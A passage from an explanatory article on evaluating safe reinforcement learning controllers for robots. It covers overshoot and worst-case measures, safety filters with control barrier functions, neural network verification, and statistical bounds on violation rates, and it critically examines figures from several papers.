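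Even when overshoot is clipped correctly, averaging it over perturbations can hide a complete failure at one of them. Suppose a walker with a budget of 0.1 stays within it at eight thigh lengths and is unsafe at every step at the ninth. Its average overshoot is 0.1, the same as if it were 0.1 over budget at all nine lengths. Its worst-case overshoot is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

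SR3C-D4PG has the second-best penalised return in the table, but Mankowitz and colleagues found that it tends to do badly when the changes become large. Anyone choosing from the averages alone would miss this.

A tester can produce a failure by making the change extreme enough, so the worst result needs context. The four-legged robot's shins were 0.25 long in the original simulator and 0.85 to 1.2 long in the tests, so even the shortest test shin was more than three times the original length. A failure at 1.2 is weak evidence about a robot with slightly worn legs. A plot of overshoot against the altered property, marked at the value where the controller first exceeds its budget, is more useful.

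A tester can also measure the highest cost at any moment in a run. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits this peak instead of the total cost of an episode. The method was tested on a cart and pole under random changes in gravity, with a spread of 2.0, compared with at most 0.5 in training. A controller trained with a standard Lagrangian method exceeded the peak limit. One trained with the peak-cost method under normal gravity stayed below it, and one trained with the same method under varying gravity had a peak cost of zero.

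The last two differ more than a pass-or-fail verdict shows. The cart should stay within 1 unit of the centre. Beyond that, its cost equals its distance from the centre. The limit on the peak cost is 2, so a cart that reaches 1.9 passes even though it is well outside the safe region. The cart stayed in the safe region throughout only if its peak cost is zero.

### How the choice of perturbations limits the claim

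Mankowitz and colleagues chose their test values by hand, which they describe as common practice, since engineers often know which changes to expect. Five of their six sweeps go in only one direction. For example, every test thigh is shorter than the original and every test torso is longer, so the results give no evidence about long thighs or short torsos. Each task also changes only one property, although wear in a real machine can affect several at once. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) tests changes in both directions, with the training value in the middle of the tested range.

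The property a tester alters can matter more than the size of the change. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) trained controllers on five tasks from the same suite, allowing at most 100 unsafe steps in 1,000, and measured how often the controllers met this limit across a range of altered simulators. Controllers given ordinary safe training met it in 51% of cases. Training on random variations of the property altered in the test, a form of domain randomisation, raised this to 76%, but training on variations of a different property gave little protection, with a success rate of only 55%.

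Queeney and Benosman's own method trains in one simulator and randomly exaggerates or shrinks each observed movement, giving more weight to the variants with high costs. It reached a success rate of 80% without information about which property would change. Because a success rate doesn't show how large the violations are, they also report average cost. Compared with ordinary safe training, their method roughly halved average cost, while training on the wrong property raised it by 2%.

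The same design works outside robotics, for instance with unseen patients or tighter limits on a power grid. In every field, though, the altered simulators may all miss something about the real system. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used domain randomisation to train controllers for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The controllers met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real machines, over five runs with the car and ten with the Go1. This is partly because a limit on the average cost over many simulated variants permits high costs in some of them, and the real machine may resemble one of those.

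### Unused budget

Robust training can also make a controller too cautious. On the walker with altered thighs, Mankowitz and colleagues found that two DMPO-based controllers trained for the worst-case cost stayed far below the budget on both the original and the altered robot. They concluded that such methods may find overly conservative solutions. Overshoot does not measure this caution, because it is zero whether a controller uses 99% of its budget or none of it. Testers can measure it by also reporting the budget minus the average cost, without clipping negative values to zero.

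Unused budget is only a problem if the controller could have earned more reward by using it, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the D4PG comparison, the controller with the lowest overshoot also had the highest return on altered robots. As and colleagues got a similar result on the real race car. Their SPiDR method adds a penalty wherever the simulated variants' predictions of what happens next differ, which makes the car slower. The car still outperformed one trained with plain domain randomisation, which often ran past its target.

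In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' experiment on a running cheetah robot with a torque limit, the controller that learned under varying gravity had lower returns than some of its rivals during training, but the highest return in a test with altered gravity. The training returns are not a fair comparison because this controller trained under harder conditions. Running every frozen controller under both the original and the altered gravity would show how much its caution lowers the return when nothing has changed.

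### Changes during a run

The altered robots described so far kept the same body for a whole episode, but a robot can also lose a leg in the middle of a job. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) simulates cheetah and ant robots that lose or regain legs every million steps while their controllers keep learning. The speed limit never changed, but violations rose just after each change of body for every method whose costs the paper plots.

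A similar problem occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to do small household jobs without tipping over a coffee mug. A safe algorithm called CPO had a burst of violations when the job changed from closing a faucet to pushing a button, and another when the button job came up again. A second algorithm, Safe EWC, avoided the bursts but succeeded in only 14% of its attempts, compared with 85% for CPO. The study's tables add up costs over millions of steps, so they don't show whether a total came from a few bursts or built up steadily.

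Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, defines three measures that preserve the timing:

- PeakRisk is the highest violation rate in any window of 1,000 consecutive steps.
- The early violation rate is the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a switch in conditions, averaged over all switches.
- The late violation rate is the same for steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch.

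If a run of 20,000 steps has 200 unsafe ones, its overall violation rate is 1%. If all 200 fall within one 1,000-step window, PeakRisk is 20%. Despite its name, PeakRisk measures how often unsafe steps occur and is unrelated to peak violation. A high early rate followed by a low late rate indicates that the controller recovers from a switch, while two high rates indicate that it doesn't. The comparison is also useful for frozen controllers, because they can't learn to adapt to a lasting mismatch.

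Tomashevskiy tested the measures on a simulated car merging onto a highway, where the traffic switches between regimes that differ in density, speed and aggressiveness. The proposed method forecasts how much conditions are about to change and compares the forecast with changes the controller has recovered from before. If the coming change looks too large, the method can penalise risky actions in the reward, use a shield to replace them with safer ones, or both. The results are averages over ten seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

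| Method | Early violation rate | PeakRisk | Late violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% ± 0.7 | 8.4% ± 0.4 | 7.0% ± 0.5 |
| Penalty only | 5.6% ± 2.2 | 4.2% ± 2.7 | 6.0% ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 1.7 | 3.1% ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4% ± 1.0 | 5.4% ± 1.0 | 4.0% ± 0.3 |

The combined method has the lowest early rate, though its interval overlaps with the shield's. The shield alone has the lowest PeakRisk and late rate. These numbers are weak evidence about recovery because the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step. Each "early" window therefore contains about 500 further switches, as does every 1,000 steps of a "late" window, which probably explains why the unprotected car's early and late rates are almost the same. Even the slowest switching in the study averaged one switch per 100 steps, and measuring recovery with these windows would require at least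 5,000 steps between switches.

Some of the figures also contradict the definitions. Each early window is 1,000 steps long and each late window consists of two 1,000-step windows, so the average violation rate over either kind can't exceed PeakRisk. Yet the penalty-only car has an early rate of 5.6% and a late rate of 6.0% with a PeakRisk of 4.2%, and the shield-only car's early rate is also above its PeakRisk.

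The cars were still learning during the 20,000 steps that the table covers, so the rates don't describe finished controllers. Tomashevskiy also doesn't report return, and acknowledges that task performance needs a fuller analysis. Without that analysis, readers can't tell a car that avoids collisions by driving well from one that avoids them by hardly merging.

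## Robots behind a safety filter: fewer violations, and what else changes

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine and changes actions that look unsafe. Examples include the shield on Tomashevskiy's merging car and a filter that cuts an insulin dose when blood sugar is already low. Tests measure the controller and the filter together, so a low violation rate may be due to either. Testers therefore also need to record how much the filter changes the controller's actions and whether the robot still completes its task.

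### How a control barrier filter works

Many robot filters use a control barrier function, $h$, which assigns each state of the system a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. For a cart that must stay within 0.2 metres of the middle of its track, $h = 0.2 - p$ is the distance left before the right-hand limit, where $p$ is the cart's position relative to the middle. A second function, $p + 0.2$, gives the distance to the left-hand limit.

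At each control step, the filter works as follows:

1. It receives the current state $x_t$ and the controller's proposed action $u_{\text{nom}}$.
2. It uses a model of the system to predict how an action $u$ would change $h$.
3. Among the actions the motors can carry out, it finds the one closest to the proposal that keeps $h$ high enough at the next step:

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

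4. It sends that action to the motors. A proposal that already meets the condition goes through unchanged.

The constant $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the remaining margin the system may use in one step. A cart at 0.1 metres has a margin of 0.1. With $\eta = 0.9$ the next margin must be at least 0.01, so the cart may move to 0.19. With $\eta = 0.5$ it may only move to 0.15. Either way the margin can't become negative, so a cart that starts in the safe region stays there.

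This guarantee requires an accurate model. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) learned a Koopman model from 10,000 steps of random movement. The model predicts linearly from an extended list of state features, which keeps the third step quick to solve. They then measured its prediction errors on 2,000 further steps and added the 95th percentile, $\rho$, to the right-hand side of the condition as a safety margin.

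### When no action meets the condition

The guarantee also requires that a suitable action exists. A cart already moving fast near its limit may be unable to stop in time. *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that formal guarantees for these filters generally assume unlimited motor power, and that real motor limits can leave the filter without a solution.

A common remedy is to let the filter miss the condition by an amount $\xi \ge 0$, called slack, at a heavy penalty $\lambda\xi^2$. This weakens the guarantee. According to *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026), if the slack never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the system stays where $h \ge -\varepsilon/\eta$. This region is larger than the safe one by an amount that depends on $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a slack of 0.01 metres at every step could let the cart drift 0.1 metres past its limit.

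Four measures describe what the filter is doing:

- The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the filter changes the action by more than a small tolerance.
- The slack rate is the share of steps with positive slack.
- The infeasibility rate is the share of steps on which no available action satisfies all constraints.
- The minimum $h$ is the lowest value in an episode. If $h$ is a distance to a limit, a positive minimum is the narrowest margin and a negative one gives the peak violation.

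The slack rate and the infeasibility rate are easy to confuse. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, a squared penalty generally leaves a little slack whenever the filter has to intervene, even if a fully compliant action exists. With one active constraint and no motor limit in the way, the slack is

$$\xi = \frac{g}{1 + 2\lambda a^2}$$

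where $g$ is the amount by which the proposed action misses the condition and $a$ is the change in $h$ per unit of action. Kushwaha and Biron set $\lambda$ to 10,000. If $a$ is 1, the slack is $g/20{,}001$, which is harmless but still positive. A slack rate should therefore count only values above a stated tolerance.

Infeasibility rates have a similar flaw, because general-purpose solvers do not distinguish a numerical failure from a problem that has no solution, as Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. For filters with a single constraint, their method separates certified infeasibility from unresolved cases.

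### Zero violations on the cart-pole

Kushwaha and Biron compared four versions of the learning algorithm SAC: plain, with their filter, with a reward penalty for violations, and with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained each version with three seeds and tested it on ten episodes per seed, which is too few to rule out rare violations. The table shows three of their six tasks. A cart has to balance a pole while staying within 0.2 metres of the centre, a small drone has to follow a path above a minimum height, and a two-legged robot has to obey a speed limit.

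| Task | Version | Return | "Cost" | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | Plain | 88.5 | 9.6 | 23.0% |
| | Filter | 88.6 | 9.6 | 0.0% |
| | Penalty | 54.4 | 3.2 | 21.8% |
| | Multiplier | 34.0 | 1.7 | 20.4% |
| Drone, path following | Plain | 195.8 | 31.4 | 12.5% |
| | Filter | 170.6 | 32.3 | 0.4% |
| | Penalty | 192.7 | 1.7 | 0.7% |
| | Multiplier | 194.3 | 3.8 | 1.5% |
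| Walker | Plain | 3,803 | 778 | 77.8% |
| | Filter | 2,607 | 66 | 37.0% |
| | Penalty | 2,826 | 131 | 13.1% |
| | Multiplier | 2,801 | 33 | 3.3% |

On the cart-pole, the filter looks ideal. The filtered version never breaks the limit, while the plain version breaks it on 23% of steps, and their returns are almost the same. The penalty lowers return a lot and hardly reduces violations, although return with the penalty varies widely between seeds (±38.1).

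The cost column makes this result hard to interpret. Both versions have a cost of 9.6, and the paper does not define cost. For the three unfiltered versions of the walker, cost is exactly 1,000 times the violation rate, so it seems to count unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. If it also counts unsafe steps on the cart-pole, a controller with no violations should have a cost of zero, not 9.6. Cost may instead measure performance there, in which case equal values would be unremarkable. The cart-pole and drone tasks come from the benchmark *safe-control-gym* (2021), where "cost" can mean a quadratic tracking cost.

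The reported minimum $h$, about 1.94, raises a further doubt, because a cart within 0.2 metres of the centre can't be more than 0.2 metres from its nearer limit. The filter may have used a wider limit or different units. If the limit was 2.4 metres, a margin of 1.94 would put the cart 0.46 metres from the centre, outside the permitted range. If it was 2 metres, the cart moved at most 0.06 metres from the centre and the 0% is correct.

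There is also little evidence that the filter did much. On the related task where the cart follows a moving target, it intervened on only about 0.02% of steps at the end of training. Kushwaha and Biron take this to mean the controller had learned the constraint. But a force changes a cart's speed before it changes its position, so the filter can barely affect a barrier based on position alone in a single step. They solved this problem for the drone by including vertical speed in $h$, but not for the cart. Checking the recorded positions of both carts against the same 0.2-metre limit would settle the question.

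### Where the filter did less well

On the drone task, the filter cut violations from 12.5% to 0.4%, but the simple penalty achieved 0.7% with a higher return and a far lower cost. Even with speed included, one unit of action changed the drone's $h$ by only about 0.002. By the formula above, slack would then absorb about 91% of any shortfall and the filter would correct the rest. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the drone's uneven returns to moments when the motors could not meet the condition, but a penalty weight too low for this task could have the same effect.

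The drone results also show that the average minimum $h$, like average cost, can hide the worst episodes. It was positive on both drone tasks, between 0.24 and 0.36, although the drone was in violation on 0.4% of steps. Reports should therefore also give the lowest $h$ over all test episodes.

On the walker, the multiplier had violations on 3.3% of steps, against 37.0% for the filter, and a slightly higher return. The filter had a lower cost than the penalty (66 against 131) but almost three times the violation rate. On a running cheetah robot, the filter lowered the violation rate only from 97.9% to 82.8%, while return fell by 70%.

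Kushwaha and Biron attribute these failures to the linear model, which poorly predicts the sudden changes in speed when feet hit the ground. The error margin $\rho$ was therefore 0.698 for the walker and 1.782 for the cheetah, compared with 0.0009 for the cart-pole. They argue that the large margin makes the condition either impossible to meet or, once the robot is far outside the safe region, trivially easy. The second claim doesn't fit their formula. At the walker's reported minimum of $h = -7.81$, the condition requires the next value to be at least $0.1 \times (-7.81) + 0.698 = -0.08$, an almost complete recovery in one step. That is far more likely to be impossible than easy, which would also explain the high slack rates on both robots. Either way, $\rho$ is a useful early warning because engineers can calculate it before training.

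### The controller underneath

A low violation rate can also come from a filter that overrides a useless controller, and a low intervention rate can accompany frequent violations. When Kushwaha and Biron tightened the walker's filter from $\eta = 0.9$ to 0.7, violations dropped from 37.0% to 6.7%. But the filter was intervening on 85% of steps, and the return fell from 2,607 to about 26 because the robot had hardly learned to walk. At $\eta = 0.5$ the filter intervened on only 6.2% of steps, but the robot violated its limit on 84.5% of steps, because the filter's condition was usually impossible to meet and slack relaxed it. The 0.7 and 0.5 variants had one seed each.

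The most direct way to judge the controller is to switch the filter off in simulation. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. A controller trained behind a filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter and 38.7% without it. A controller trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4%, so training behind the filter had left the first controller more dependent on it. Adding a reward penalty for actions that needed correction largely solved this, raising success to 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it.

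If a controller will only run with a safety filter, the pair is the right thing to test. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, each controller trains and operates with the same filter, and learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. A filter need not reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a valid filter gave zero violations with the same return as unfiltered methods or better, while an approximate one reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The result without the filter still matters when the filter relies on a camera or a learned model, because it indicates what happens if either fails.

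### From joint violations to falls

A safety filter enforces only the constraints it is given. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put a filter on a walking controller for the Unitree H1 humanoid robot. The filter limits joint position, speed and torque and prevents the robot's parts from colliding with each other, but it has no constraint on balance. One version of the filter stays as close as possible to the controller's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques would cause.

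On the real robot, in runs of about a minute, both versions greatly reduced violations.

| Violations per second | Controller alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, real robot | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Total, simulation | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in torque violations, which capping the torque commands would also have removed. Muraccioli and colleagues did not test a capped controller on the real robot. For the other limits combined, the controller alone had 1.07 violations per second, between the rates with the two filters, and the acceleration version of the filter made speed violations more frequent. The zero violation rates in simulation did not carry over to the hardware. The robot's official model was off by more than 8 kilograms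 in mass, and the corrected model was still imperfect.

The survival tests ran only in simulation because of the risk to the hardware. Each controller had 200 trials on uneven ground, from the same set of starting conditions. A trial ended when the robot fell, exceeded a safety limit by a set amount or reached 60 seconds. Without the filter, 79% of trials ended because a joint exceeded its limits. With the filter, far fewer trials ended that way, and 42–53% ended in a fall. The median survival time was 10 to 11 seconds in every case.

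The filter may not have caused those falls. A trial that stops at the first joint violation can't show whether the robot would have fallen a second later, so when the filter prevents violations, more trials end in falls. A second simulated test, with fast walking on flat ground, supports this explanation. The unfiltered robot broke a limit after a median of 2.59 seconds, while the filtered robots lasted 2.96 and 3.10 seconds and fell every time. When Muraccioli and colleagues let the unfiltered robot continue after violations, it lasted about as long as the filtered ones.

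On the uneven ground, the filter sometimes had no solution. The infeasibility rate was about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. In those cases, the filter either damped the joints or returned control to the original controller with capped torques. Neither choice significantly affected survival.

The filter is an improvement for an owner worried about worn joints, but for someone standing next to the robot, a fall after ten seconds is a failure even if every joint stayed within its limits. A violation rate therefore needs an outcome measure beside it, such as falls, survival time or completed tasks. Muraccioli and colleagues give a good example on a real robot arm. When started from an unfamiliar position, the unfiltered arm exceeded a joint limit and shut down, while the filtered arm did neither. In ordinary reaching movements, the filter changed the arm's deviation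 from its usual path by less than 0.5 millimetres.

Testers can also combine safety and outcome in one measure. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the safe success rate, the share of runs in which the robot finishes its task without a collision. The tests used a real arm whose controllers had learned by imitating human demonstrations, with an obstacle always in the way and 20 runs per condition. For one model, adding a filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 0% to 100% on both tasks, but success fell from 30% to 5% on one and from 45% to 5% on the other. The filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered. The safe success rate rose from 0% to 5% on both tasks, because every success without the filter had included a collision. After training on more varied demonstrations, the same model reached safe success rates of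 65% to 90% with the filter, and the collision-free rate stayed at 100%.

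## An aquatic robot: what test runs miss and how many are needed

The measurements so far all come from recording test runs, so they cover only the situations that came up. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) added a mathematical analysis of the trained neural networks, which doesn't depend on test runs. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli trained controllers for a small water-monitoring boat in a simulator with moving waves. Controllers with similar returns differed widely in how they could react to a nearby obstacle.

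The boat makes ten decisions a second. Its network has 17 inputs: 15 laser distance readings from the half-circle ahead, plus the direction and distance of the target. In the version trained with an algorithm called PER, the network scores seven steering actions and the boat takes the highest-scoring one. Averaged over ten random seeds, these controllers reached about 95% of their targets by the end of training.

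Marchesini and colleagues then stated three properties that a sensible controller should have and calculated the share of inputs for which the network violates each one. The table covers the three seeds with the highest success rates.

| Property | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle near on the left: go straight or turn right | 9.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Obstacle near on the right: go straight or turn left | 3.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
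| Obstacles near on both sides: go straight | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

Each figure is an average over the best five or ten networks saved during one training run (the paper gives both numbers). Someone choosing by return or success rate would have had little reason to prefer seed 3. Seeds don't always differ this much. With a second algorithm, which sets the power of the two motors directly, the share for the first property was 1.3% for all three seeds.

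### How the verification divides the inputs

The method, interval analysis, replaces each input number with a range and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output. If the highest possible score of every forbidden action is below the lowest possible score of some allowed action, the property holds for the whole range of inputs. If the reverse is true, the network violates the property throughout. If the ranges overlap, the program splits the input range into smaller ranges and checks each one.

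In this invented example, the controller has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and an obstacle is near on the left. The score for turning left is $3x$, and the score for turning right is always 2. The controller therefore turns left, toward the obstacle, whenever $x$ is above two thirds.

| Range of $x$ | Score for turning left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | property holds |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.5 to 2.25 | undecided |
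| 0.75 to 1 | 2.25 to 3 | violated |

At this point the violating share is between 25% and 50%. One more split narrows the range to between 25% and 37.5%, and further splits bring both bounds closer to the true value of 33.3%. With 17 inputs and thousands of network weights, the program needs far more pieces, but computers can check them in parallel.

### A share of inputs is not a probability

Marchesini and colleagues call the violating share an upper bound on the real probability of undesired behaviour. This is not true in general, because some inputs occur more often than others. If $x$ is above two thirds in 90% of the boat's encounters with an obstacle on the left, the controller in the example turns the wrong way in 90% of them, although the share is only 33%. If $x$ never exceeds two thirds in practice, the controller never makes this mistake.

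*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the same share for neural networks in general and states that it is the probability of a violation only if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the region. Real laser readings are not distributed this way, because a wall gives neighbouring beams similar distances, while uniform sampling picks each beam's distance independently. The paper calls the share the "violation rate", which is easy to confuse with the share of test steps or episodes in violation.

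A violating decision doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because one wrong action lasts a tenth of a second and the next may correct it. But a boat that satisfies all three properties could still hit something straight ahead, because none of them covers that case.

The check is still useful for comparing controllers and finding their weak points. It also lists the violating pieces. Searching the whole list took less than 0.09 seconds, so Marchesini and colleagues suggested that the boat could look up each situation before acting and avoid the bad decisions, which would amount to a safety filter.

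### What newer verification can handle

Five years later, the most mature tools still check one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). They have become much faster by giving up exactness. On a small collision-avoidance network called VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every unsafe input. An approximate method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a simulated lunar lander, it covered about 76% in 59 seconds.

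The survey lists controllers with memory as an open problem, because their actions depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones, and it is hard to calculate which memory states can occur. The boat's network had a memory layer, but the three properties restrict only its 17 current inputs, so the 0.0% for seed 3 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Checking single decisions also leaves out what happens next. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, verified the controller and the system together. Their program takes a box of possible starting states, calculates boxes that contain every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats this from the new boxes. If no box touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe from every starting state in the first box, provided the model of the system is correct.

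One of their tasks is a docking manoeuvre that takes more than 850 steps to verify. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had certified the full starting region, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger one. They trained three controllers with different seeds, whose average rewards were 3.07, 2.99 and 3.00. In test runs from the starting region, the first two were always safe, but the third was safe in only 75.9% of runs. This supports the finding from the boat, this time with actual violations. The second controller passed verification unchanged. The other two passed after the program changed their actions in a tiny part of the state space.

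Another controller, for a simulated car that has to avoid two obstacles, had no unsafe runs in 1,000 tests but failed verification. The program found a possible collision three steps after the start. It altered the steering in 39 small regions, some of which the test runs had almost never entered, and the revised controller then passed. The original controller may have had a rare fault that 1,000 runs missed. But the calculated boxes are larger than the true set of reachable states, so one of them may have touched an obstacle that the car could never hit. So a failed verification is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe.

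These systems have only a few state variables, and their controllers are a special type that takes the same action throughout each small region. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) likewise note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. For most robots, test runs are still the main evidence.

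### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a controller violates a limit in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If the true violation probability were above the bound, a test with no violations would happen less than 5% of the time.

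| Clean runs | Upper bound | Violations could be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 run in 4 |
| 20 | 14% | 1 run in 7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 run in 34 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1 run in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 run in 334 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 run in 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 run in 10,000 |

The robot arm had no collisions when it used its filter, but with only 20 runs per condition, it could still collide in one run out of seven. Kushwaha and Biron tested each controller for ten episodes, which is too few to rule out a violation in one episode out of four. Even after 1,500 runs without a violation, a boat that makes 20 trips a day could still have one every 25 days.

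A single violation changes the bound less than one might expect. With one violating run in 100, it rises from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, so a tester can't count the 1,000 steps of one episode as 1,000 trials. The runs must also come from the conditions the controller will face in use. A test without violations in calm water gives no bound for storms, so testers also need to test the controller across a range of altered conditions.

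The tester must also choose the controller before looking at the results. Suppose an engineer has ten controllers that each violate a limit in 3% of runs, tests each of them 100 times and picks one with no violations. Each controller has a 4.8% chance of a clean record, so there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten has one. The engineer would then report an upper bound of 3.0% on the violation rate, largely due to luck. Testing the chosen controller on a fresh set of runs solves this.

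### Statistical model checking

Software can automate these calculations. In statistical model checking, a program simulates many runs, checks each one against a stated property and reports an estimate with a margin of error. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that an early version for neural controllers required a formal model of the task, which few reinforcement learning benchmarks have. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues removed this requirement in *PyDSMC* with a tool that works on any simulator with the widely used Gymnasium interface. The tester can either set the precision and let the tool run until it reaches it, or set the number of runs and accept the resulting precision.

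The choice of statistical method matters most when violations are rare. The textbook interval for an average is

$$\hat{X} \pm \frac{z\,s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the average over $k$ runs, $s$ their standard deviation and $z$ about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If no run has a violation, both $\hat{X}$ and $s$ are zero, so the interval is exactly zero with no margin of error, even after ten runs. Gros and colleagues include such methods because they are standard, but for safety-critical uses they favour "sound" methods, which guarantee the stated confidence for every possible violation probability. The upper bound in the table is of this kind.

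Estimating the probability of a rare event precisely also takes many runs. The tool's default target is an error of 5% of the estimated value. For a violation that happens in one run out of 100, reaching that target takes about 150,000 runs by the usual approximation. A tester who only needs to know that the probability is below some limit can stop much earlier.

### One controller or the training method

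The bound applies only to the controller that was tested. Training the same algorithm with another seed gives a different controller, which may behave very differently. More runs with one controller therefore can't show that the algorithm reliably produces safe ones. In a test of the algorithm, each trained controller counts as one trial. Even if five out of five are safe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe controllers is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%.

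Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested each algorithm in 1,500 runs, a large number for this field, with 300 runs from each of five trained controllers. If none of the 1,500 runs has a violation, the bound of 0.2% applies to the average of the five controllers, and the bound for any one of them is 1.0%. The paper reports mean costs to two decimal places, not the number of runs with violations. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a printed mean of 0.00 could still include up to seven unsafe steps across the 1,500 runs, so readers can't tell whether the zero-violation bound applies.

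The same results show how much one seed can matter. On a speed-limited cheetah robot, a standard algorithm called PPO-Lag had a mean cost of 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341.14. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be at most $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24) times their mean, and reaches this maximum only if four of them are zero. Here the ratio is 2.23, so if the spread is between the five controllers, as seems likely, one had a cost of about 763 per episode and the other four had almost none. An engineer who trained only one controller would probably have concluded that the algorithm was safe.

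The opposite mistake is to reject a good controller because others trained with the same algorithm did badly. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared averages over five seeds with a statistical model check of the best seed for each algorithm. On a car-racing task, PPO-Lag looked unsafe on average, with large differences between seeds, but its best controller was safe, although neither it nor any other algorithm's controller ever reached the goal. On a navigation task, PPO-Lag and a version without any safety constraint looked equally unsafe on average, but the unconstrained controller was clearly worse in the model check. Some of the difference between the averages and the check may arise because the check left out the random variation in actions used in training.

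An engineer deciding whether to install a particular controller needs many runs of that controller, while a researcher comparing algorithms needs more seeds and should report each seed's result separately.

### The largest violation depends on the number of runs

Peak violation has a different problem because it tends to grow with the number of runs. If a severe violation happens in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 10% for 10 runs, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,500. Two laboratories could test the same controller and report very different peaks because one did more runs.

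Suppose the largest excess in each run follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 degree, so small excesses are common and large ones increasingly rare. The expected peak over $n$ runs is then $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ degrees. For the same controller, this is 2.9 degrees for 10 runs, 5.2 for 100 and 7.9 for 1,500. The same effect made Eckel and colleagues' measure of the longest violation hard to compare between algorithms with different batch sizes.

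Reports should therefore give the number of runs with any peak and compare controllers over the same number of runs. Even then, each peak depends on a single run.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses more of the data. It is the average outcome within the worst stated share of runs. For the worst 5% of $N$ runs, with violations sorted from largest to smallest as $v_1, v_2, \dots$,

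$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i, \qquad k = 0.05\,N$$

Suppose two controllers each have 100 test runs, of which 95 are clean. The other five have these violations:

| Controller | Five worst runs | Average of all runs | CVaR (worst 5%) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 10 | 40 |
| D | 14, 14, 13, 12, 12 | 0.65 | 13 | 14 |

C has a lower CVaR than D, but D has a lower peak. C is better if the harm is proportional to the size of the violation, as with gradual wear. D is better if a part breaks at 30. In that case, the most useful measure is the probability of exceeding 30, with an upper bound from the formula for clean runs.

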